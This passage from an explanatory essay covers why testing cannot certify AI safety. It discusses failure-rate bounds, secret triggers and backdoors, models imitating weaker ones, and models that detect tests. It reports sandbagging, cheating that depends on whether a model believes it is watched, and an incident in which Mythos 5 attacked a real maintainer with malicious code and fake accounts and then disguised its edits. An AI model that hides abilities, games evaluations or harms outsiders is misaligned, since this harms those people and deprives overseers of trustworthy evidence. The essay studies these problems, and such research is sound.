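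Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model has learned a trick that earned reward in training without doing the job properly. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers mostly blame differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the model's tools behaved, and think engineers can reduce them. On the whole, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation did better where rates had changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

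Even this sample left out business customers, programmers who build on the model, conversations with attached files, and anything users hadn't yet thought to ask.

Another language model usually grades each answer, because no team of people can read 3 million conversations. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles. If it never recognises some kind of failure, even a billion tests provide no evidence about that kind. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 will produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests, and someone has to sort through them to find the three or so real failures expected at a rate of one in a million.

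Test results aren't independent when testers ask variations of a few questions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. Models choose their words partly at random, so one safe answer shows only that an unsafe one isn't very likely.

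With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would by itself report harmful answers to 63% of requests. But the same grader found harmful answers to only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even 10,000 answers to one question provide rather little evidence about similar questions.

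The same problem affects tasks that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the best of them scored 92.4%.

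Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each question right would get four in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row 54% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. These numbers don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But they show that a model can be able to do a simple task and still not do it reliably, which an average score on single tries doesn't show.

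Finally, past test results predict future behaviour only if conditions stay similar. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison. Attackers also learn, and once a working prompt spreads, the rate measured in last month's conversations no longer predicts the current one.

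Strictly, tests passed before a model is retrained or put to a new use no longer count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a rule for self-driving cars that gives partial credit for old evidence if the assessor has grounds to think the new conditions are no more dangerous. In its worked example, 200 driving scenarios passed in the new conditions give 84.4% confidence that the car is safe enough. Another 1,000 from the old conditions raise this to 89.9%, and after that the benefit levels off. A developer could try the same with successive versions of a model, but would need evidence that retraining had made nothing worse.

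### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate how likely rare failures are without running enough tests to see them directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, 2025) starts from the chance that a given query produces a bad answer, called its elicitation probability. This is tiny for most queries but much higher for a few. As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a regular way.

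The forecasting method converts each query's elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. The points fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set, such as the worst of 90,000 when testers have tried only 900.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000 for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they are useful as warnings but can't serve as the upper limit that a certificate needs. To be cautious, a developer would have to add a wide margin, which would cancel much of the forecast's benefit. Jones and colleagues also assume that real queries resemble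 the test queries, and they didn't study attackers who adapt. They checked their forecasts on sets up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. They expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but verifying that would require the huge test the method is meant to avoid.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers by altering its internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives them often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, then the original's failure rate is about one in 10,000. This method matched brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. An outside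 tester would need access to the model's internals to use it, and the result still depends on the grader.

A third method needs no access to the model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) look for answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. They start with random prompts, keep the ones with the worst results, generate more prompts near those, and repeat the process. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent one in 1,000 of the original population, and after six rounds one in a million. They got estimates from as few as 200 queries, including for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

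Eshra and colleagues, though, used a mathematical formula to assemble the prompts from word fragments so that the probabilities would be well defined. They say their figures don't estimate how often anything happens in real use. The OpenAI simulation does use real conversations, but its researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three in 100,000, which is the bound that 100,000 clean tests would give. At 100 million tasks a day, a fault just below that threshold would cause nearly 3,000 failures a day.

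## Conditions that the tests leave out

The calculations so far assume that the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which the model will be used. But testers sample from the harms, uses and abilities they have thought of, and they test the model as it is that day. The measured failure rate leaves out anything outside that sample, and running more of the same tests doesn't change that.

### Four gaps in coverage

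Tests leave out some hazards because nobody listed them. Suppose an electricity company tests its billing assistant for leaks of names, addresses and account numbers, and finds none. A burglar asks the assistant whether the latest bill for a certain house is unusually low. The answer "yes, much lower than usual" would pass the leak test because it contains no name, address or account number, but it suggests that the owners are away.

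Listing the threats to test for is harder with more capable models, because they may find threats that experts haven't thought of and so can't write tests for. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model trained partly on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that human experts have missed.

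Testers may also know about a hazard but test too few of the uses where it arises. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives include hardly any snow. Its average score may be excellent, but a customer in a snowy region will meet snow on nearly every trip. Some uses are too dangerous to sample at all. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* points out that no language model has ever had real power over humanity, such as control of critical infrastructure, so researchers can only simulate this and hope that the results carry over.

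A third gap arises when testers fail to draw out an ability that the model has. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, then ran the same model with better scaffolding (software that organises its work and gives it tools), and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone who had based security measures on the 5% score would have badly underestimated the model. Barnett and Thiergart use this case to show how far a test score can fall short of what a model can do.

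Finally, the system can change after the tests. The electricity company might let its assistant issue refunds, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards. In one, overtraining on as few as ten harmless examples was enough. Some experimental systems keep adjusting their weights during use. Even a model with fixed weights can pick up a skill from the text it is given, so a model that narrowly fails one step of a dangerous task in the tests may complete that step once a user pastes in the right instructions.

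### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers haven't found the right prompt, tools or extra training.

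Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse, because human attackers also have to draw dangerous abilities out of the model. If testers are better at this than any attacker and still find nothing dangerous, attackers will probably fail too. Testers can have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and permission to fine-tune them. But these advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a determined government. The argument doesn't work for a model that pursues its own aims, because such a model might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out.

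Their main claim still holds in 2026. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes it as "by now a commonplace" among people who evaluate AI. The reasoning about misuse holds too, and the helpful-only models that Anthropic tests are an example of the advantage testers need. A failed attempt still shows more when more effort went into it, so a month of expert work with fine-tuning is much better evidence than an afternoon of prompting.

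Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that evals could forecast what future models will be able to do. Some developers plan to watch for early signs of a dangerous skill and add safeguards when those signs appear. This plan depends on the signs appearing before the skill, but a single improvement in training could produce both at once.

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that researchers lacked even theoretical approaches for measuring propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. That claim is now too broad, because OpenAI has since measured propensities by simulating ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave. However, the simulation covers situations much like those that users already bring to ChatGPT. Barnett and Thiergart were most worried about new situations, and about models that recognise a test and behave differently in it.

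### A trigger in one input in a million

Suppose the billing assistant is flawless except that it reveals another customer's details whenever a message contains an account number in an old format. One conversation in a million contains such a number. The chance that 100,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

Even a million tests would miss it 37% of the time.

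The test result is still correct despite the missed fault. By the 3/p rule, 100,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below three in 100,000, and the true rate is one in a million. Suppose the company then buys a smaller supplier whose customers still have the old numbers, and the format starts to appear in one conversation in 100. The failure rate rises to one in 100, more than 300 times the upper bound the tests supported, even though the model hasn't changed and nobody has hidden anything.

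### Hidden context

Srivastava gives a general model of this kind of case. In it, an AI system has an internal on-off switch that depends on the input. The system causes more harm when the switch is on, but otherwise behaves exactly like a safe one. An evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot see the switch.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| x | An input | One conversation |
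| z(x) | The switch: 1 if the input contains the trigger, otherwise 0 | 1 if there is an old account number |
| m | The number of tests | 100,000 |
| ε | The largest share of test inputs that contain the trigger | 1 in a million |
| δ | The smallest share of inputs in real use that contain it | 1 in 100 |
| ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | Average harm without and with the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 |
| L | The difference between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | 1 |

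If exactly a fraction δ of real inputs contain the trigger, the average harm in use is δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀, which is 0.01 for the billing assistant. For a safe assistant, the average harm is ℓ₀, which is zero in this example. The difference is δL.

A passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of them contains the trigger, and the results look the same for the safe and unsafe systems. The evaluator then has to give the same estimate for both. The best compromise is halfway between the true values, which is wrong by δL/2 in each case. Srivastava proves a slightly weaker statement, which is that for any method of estimation, the average error on at least one of the two systems is at least

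(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

For the billing assistant, this comes to about 0.0023, or 2.3 failures per 1,000 conversations. No statistical technique can reduce this figure, because the test results don't contain the information needed to do so.

An adaptive evaluator chooses each test after seeing the earlier answers, as red-teamers do. To show that this doesn't always help, Srivastava imagines triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, so that no answer gives a hint about where to look next. The chance of finding a trigger in m tests is then at most mε, and the minimum error is

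(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

This result is much weaker. The formula no longer contains δ, because triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in real use as in the tests. With the same numbers, the minimum error is about 0.2 in a million. The theorem therefore shows that a clever evaluator can miss a very rare failure, but not that one must miss a common failure. A red-teamer at the electricity company might well try some old bills, and a single one would expose the fault.

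### Secret triggers and undetectable backdoors

Srivastava uses cryptography to show that even clever evaluators can miss a common failure. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Srivastava considers triggers that only the holder of such a key can produce. Even if every input in real use contained such a trigger (δ = 1), no evaluator without the key could do much better than chance at telling the unsafe system from a safe one in a realistic amount of computing time.

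The proof requires that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The evaluator must also be unable to calculate the function even in the easy direction, and Srivastava acknowledges that the result fails otherwise. Someone who has the key must keep supplying triggers after release. This last condition fits sabotage better than an accident of training, since ordinary customers don't send messages that only a secret key could produce.

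The result resembles an older one in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. A backdoor is a response that someone deliberately builds into a model and that only a secret trigger sets off. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest company hired to train a model could plant a backdoor that the client could not find with any feasible amount of testing. For some simple kinds of network, the client could not find it even with access to all the weights. Srivastava's result differs in that the danger comes from whoever controls the inputs after release, rather than from whoever trains the model.

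Srivastava contrasts black-box testing with a white-box method, in which a probe reads the switch from the model's internals. The quality of the probe, γ, is the share of triggered inputs that it flags plus the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both has a γ of 0.8. To estimate the harm in use to within an error r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava calculates that it is enough to have

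(18 / γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples. The rarity of the trigger in the tests no longer matters. With the 90% probe, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.5 million conversations.

The comparison is unfair, though, because those conversations must include a sample from real use, which the black-box evaluator never gets. An evaluator who had such a sample could grade the conversations directly, and by a standard inequality, about 18,000 of them would give the same accuracy without a probe. Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes also fails when triggers are rare. With the 90% probe and a trigger in 1% of conversations, the corrected estimate of a triggered conversation's harm would be about 0.09, when the true value is 1. The theorem is therefore a better argument for collecting data from real use than for looking inside the model.

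### The same answers from different weights

Bakman and colleagues prove that black-box testing cannot certify that a model will still behave well after one more step of training, even if it behaves well now and the tests cover every possible input.

Training adjusts a model's weights, and different weights can produce identical answers. Similarly, 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 both equal 6, but adding 1 to the first number in each gives 9 and 7. Someone who had seen only the two sixes could not have predicted this difference. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for a well-behaved network there is another that gives exactly the same answers but produces a forbidden answer after a single update, even if the update has nothing to do with the forbidden subject.

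Researchers deliberately made fragile versions of two small language models. On AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, the fragile version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers 95% of the time. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, that fell to 9%. The ordinary version stayed at about 97%. In a separate experiment, the amount of material a model could conceal grew roughly in proportion to its number of trainable weights.

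These results show that such models can exist, but Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces them. Even the fragile Llama model still answered safely 92% of the time after a training step on school mathematics problems. A developer who controls every update can also test each new version before releasing it. The problem is more serious when customers fine-tune a model or a system learns during use, because the changed model may go untested.

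### What the judge can perceive

Mahran, of the software company Incorta, studies the limits of whoever judges a model's answers. Grouping the inputs that look the same to a judge divides all possible inputs into cells, which together form a partition. The model has its own partition and is at least as sharp as the judge if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the judge can. Mahran assumes that a reply depends only on which cell the input falls into, so the model has no memory of earlier tests.

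Two theorems follow. If a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the judge can, it discriminates finely enough to pass every test the judge can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. If it confuses one of those pairs, it must give both inputs the same reply. When no reply is acceptable for both, it will fail at least one, and a judge who tries both will catch it. Passing therefore shows that the model draws at least the distinctions the judge draws, but not how many more it can draw.

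Mahran illustrates this with 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, and the judge looks only at the final answer. One model can read the reasoning and another cannot, but if both reply based only on the final answer, the judge cannot tell them apart. A third model misreads 8 as 3, which the judge discovers by trying both numbers. A second judge who reads the reasoning could detect the first model's ability, but only if that model used the reasoning in its replies. If it kept ignoring the reasoning, it would still look identical to the model that cannot read it.

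If a model perfectly imitates a weaker one, no judge can tell the two apart by their behaviour. Mahran concludes that anyone who uses behavioural tests alone to argue that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. This goes further than Barnett and Thiergart's argument about effort. The second team raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% by working harder and better, but no amount of extra prompting would expose a perfect imitation.

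Perfect imitation is difficult, however, because the model would have to know how the weaker model behaves in every situation and work out the right reply each time. Mahran proves only that the model draws enough distinctions to do this, and leaves open whether it could or would. In experiments Mahran reviews, researchers trained models to imitate weaker ones unless given a password, and fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. This is consistent with the theorem because fine-tuning changes the model.

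### Proofs about every possible system

Other researchers ask whether anyone could certify an AI system with the certainty of a mathematical proof. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, defines three properties of an ideal checking procedure. It would be sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one), and tractable (its running time stays manageable as systems get larger). Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three if the system has to behave correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for highly capable future systems.

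Part of Agarwal's argument is about computation. For simple networks, in which information flows once from input to output, checking a property over all inputs is NP-hard. Every known method can take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network, and most computer scientists think that no better method exists. For systems that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure always gives the right answer, however long it runs. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953, which covers every question about what a program does, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

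Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use a contradiction to explain why no alignment checker can be perfect. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, misbehaves if the checker classifies it as aligned, and behaves well if the checker classifies it as misaligned. The checker would be wrong either way. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are restating established theorems. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, had already applied similar reasoning to whether an AI would harm people.

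Undecidability doesn't strictly apply to a language model that accepts a limited amount of text and always stops. Agarwal says so, and Melo and colleagues explain why. If the input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. But even a 20-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 10⁴⁸ possible versions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10³¹ years.

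Agents bring undecidability back in theory, because an agent runs a model repeatedly until a stopping condition is met, which may never happen. This problem can arise even with small models. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks only four units wide that repeatedly process their own output. Checking them goes from NP-hard to undecidable as the limit on the number of rounds is loosened. Melo and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on the number of steps, which makes the question decidable again, though not necessarily practical to answer.

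Agarwal also argues that a procedure that runs in a reasonable time can try only a finite number of inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's simplest example, a system contains a single number, θ, and outputs 1 whenever its input x is greater than θ. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output except when x is between those values. An evaluator who tries 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 cannot tell them apart, and has to reject both to be sure of never approving a misaligned one.

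The example also shows that the proof depends on the evaluator not knowing θ or which input to test. A single test at x = 0.05 would settle every case except θ = 0.05, and an evaluator who could read θ would need no tests. Agarwal's proof therefore covers procedures that try inputs and observe outputs, but it doesn't rule out certifying a system by examining its weights. For a large language model, though, nobody knows where the critical inputs are or can simply read the answer from billions of weights.

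Agarwal accepts that procedures can have any two of the three properties. In a small demonstration, a fast and sound method certified a 32-unit network over 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe, but gave no verdict for 64% or more of the region. The network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid, so the method may have been correct not to certify the whole region.

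### What the theorems rule out

Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software too, yet engineers still certify flight controls. They need a good argument about one particular program, not a procedure that can judge every possible program, and they can write that program to be easier to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees but also accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy enough to verify.

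The billing assistant's certificate requires much less than a proof about every input. It accepts a small chance of approving a bad system, which in Agarwal's terms means giving up perfect soundness. Agarwal agrees that such statistical assurance is possible and says that all current evals work this way. The theorems about perfect checkers therefore don't rule out this certificate. Srivastava's passive bound threatens it more directly, because the bound requires only a trigger that is rarer in the tests than in real use, without cryptography or unlimited inputs.

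These are all worst-case results. They show that some bad system could pass a given set of tests, but not how likely a developer is to have built one. Srivastava says that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden switches.

The essay in Scientific American makes a stronger claim, that researchers can never reliably extrapolate from tests to a situation where a model has gained power over humanity. Its reason is that a model that tells the truth and a model that tells the truth only until it gains that power would both fit every test so far. This is too strong as a general rule about evidence. Load tests can't rule out a bridge that holds every lorry until next Tuesday and then collapses, but people dismiss that possibility because they understand steel, and nothing in steel could keep track of the date. The worry is reasonable for language models, because nobody understands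 trained networks that well, and a language model can read a date or detect that it has been given new powers.

An assessor therefore needs some reason to think that the training method rarely produces models with dangerous hidden conditions. Tests alone can't provide that reason, just as they couldn't provide the prior confidence that Littlewood, Strigini and Rushby drew from knowing a program's design. Faults like the one with the old account numbers are probably a more pressing concern for an honest developer than secret keys or perfect imitation. They can arise without any intent to deceive, and people who know the customers can sometimes guess where to look for them.

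## Models that can tell a test from real use

The tests missed the old account numbers because no test contained one. Tests can also mislead when they contain the right situations, if the system behaves well only because it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the test would have produced the same clean results. Researchers had exposed the difference by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on real roads.

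Volkswagen's engineers wrote that switch deliberately, but training can produce something similar in a language model without anyone writing it, if test prompts share features that real requests lack. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". The term implies only that the model's words or actions depend on signs of a test, not that the model is conscious.

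In Srivastava's account of hidden triggers, ordinary use would be the trigger for a model that can tell it from a test. If the model recognised tests perfectly, the trigger would appear in no test input and in every real one (ε = 0 and δ = 1). However many tests a passive evaluator ran, its minimum error would be L/4, a quarter of the difference in harm between the safe and unsafe systems.

### Recognising a test and responding to it

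A model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It may also behave better than usual if it infers that testers want caution, or worse if it infers that nothing in the scenario is real.

Sandbagging is the narrower case in which a model deliberately gives worse answers than it could, so that it looks less capable. This matters because developers use ability scores to decide which safeguards a model needs.

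OpenAI studied sandbagging in o3, its 2025 reasoning model, with a test from Apollo Research, a company that examines models for deception. Before answering questions, the model learns that a score above some threshold will block its release or, in a control version, that a score below the threshold will. In both versions, the model also learns that it is being evaluated. During training, the model reasoned more and more about the evaluation, but only in the version where a high score would block release. The released o3 underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for a late checkpoint before safety training.

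### How often models mention the test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering, and counting how often it mentions a possible test. They can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for, which can give a very different result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a report from AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos 5 simulated hacking exercises that were really alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its chains of thought, but when asked afterwards, it identified one 45% of the time. Neither figure includes cases where a model detects a test without writing that down.

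In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recalls that an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, spontaneously mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. During one OpenAI training run, the rate of such mentions on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run trained only abilities and included no alignment tests. In a smaller run, researchers removed examples that mentioned evaluation from the training data, and the rate still rose. Hobbhahn concludes that any developer using this kind of training should expect the same.

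By June 2026, Chinese models were also detecting safety tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to rates close behind those of American models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 60% (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). The scenarios come from a popular test developed by Anthropic, so newer models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

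OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI's exercises, in which another model invented the results of tool calls, suggest a steep rise in this ability. In 24% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in 89%.

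These percentages come from different tests and count different things, so they can't be used to rank the developers. They should also be compared with rates in real use. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Models mention grading or oversight far more often in tests than in ordinary use.

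A drop in how often a model reasons about being graded isn't necessarily a good sign. On a test that tempts a model to falsify safety logs, o3 reasoned about grading and oversight in 54.9% of samples at a late checkpoint and 2.7% at release, while its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about the grader.

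### Changing what a model infers about the test

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its conduct, researchers have to change that awareness and measure the conduct. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's chain of thought. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being in an evaluation and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. Anthropic got a similar result by suppressing internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. In both cases the model resembled the Volkswagen cars only partly, because much of its conduct stayed the same.

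A single added sentence may now be enough to change how a model behaves in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had known flaws, although it cheated very little in most scenarios designed to catch cheating.

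*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a gap in the opposite direction. It looked at agents that run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, and all six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large difference. Stating the true purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from stating a false one. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

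These results fit together if a model's behaviour depends mostly on what it infers the test will reward. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test and also hinted at what it measured. A third experiment, which Apollo Research led with OpenAI's participation, isolates this factor. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes how researchers trained two copies of an o3 checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although finishing the task required editing it. The copy trained on documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of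 the time.

### The AI Security Institute's July test

AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026 raises the opposite worry, that a model might do real damage because it mistakes the real world for a test. In the worst run, Mythos 5 turned from the simulated network to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI reports that the model submitted a change containing malicious code and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

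It also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant instructions where other people's AI assistants might follow them. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that AISI has since searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

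Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI accepts part of this criticism. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and wrote that they were part of the simulation. If it attacked them because it believed this, the incident might show little about how the model treats people it recognises as real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the worst run with simulated tools and no internet access.

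An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. The researchers ran each version 25 times to see whether the agent would continue its attack or prepare to continue it. Separately, they asked the agent whether an attack would be harmful and whether it was allowed.

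With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section directly telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Its arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were also poor. For instance, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. In a review of other incidents, Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread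 evidence that it was on the real internet.

Models therefore appear to misbehave even in some cases where they think the situation is real. Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated seems at least partly a result of pursuing the task, rather than the reason it attacked. The evidence is limited because the replays were themselves simulations, and a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides it during a task. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked after saying that this would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

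The same team then tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Wrote that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
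| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because the model usually wrote that its surroundings were fake. The newer Anthropic models' rates may be too low, because these models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

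Before the incident, Anthropic's behavioural tests had rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack more than seven times as often, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue and might otherwise have made more attempts. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned alignment tests, so a gap in what Anthropic's tests covered probably explains their reassuring result better than evaluation awareness does.

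### Making tests harder to recognise

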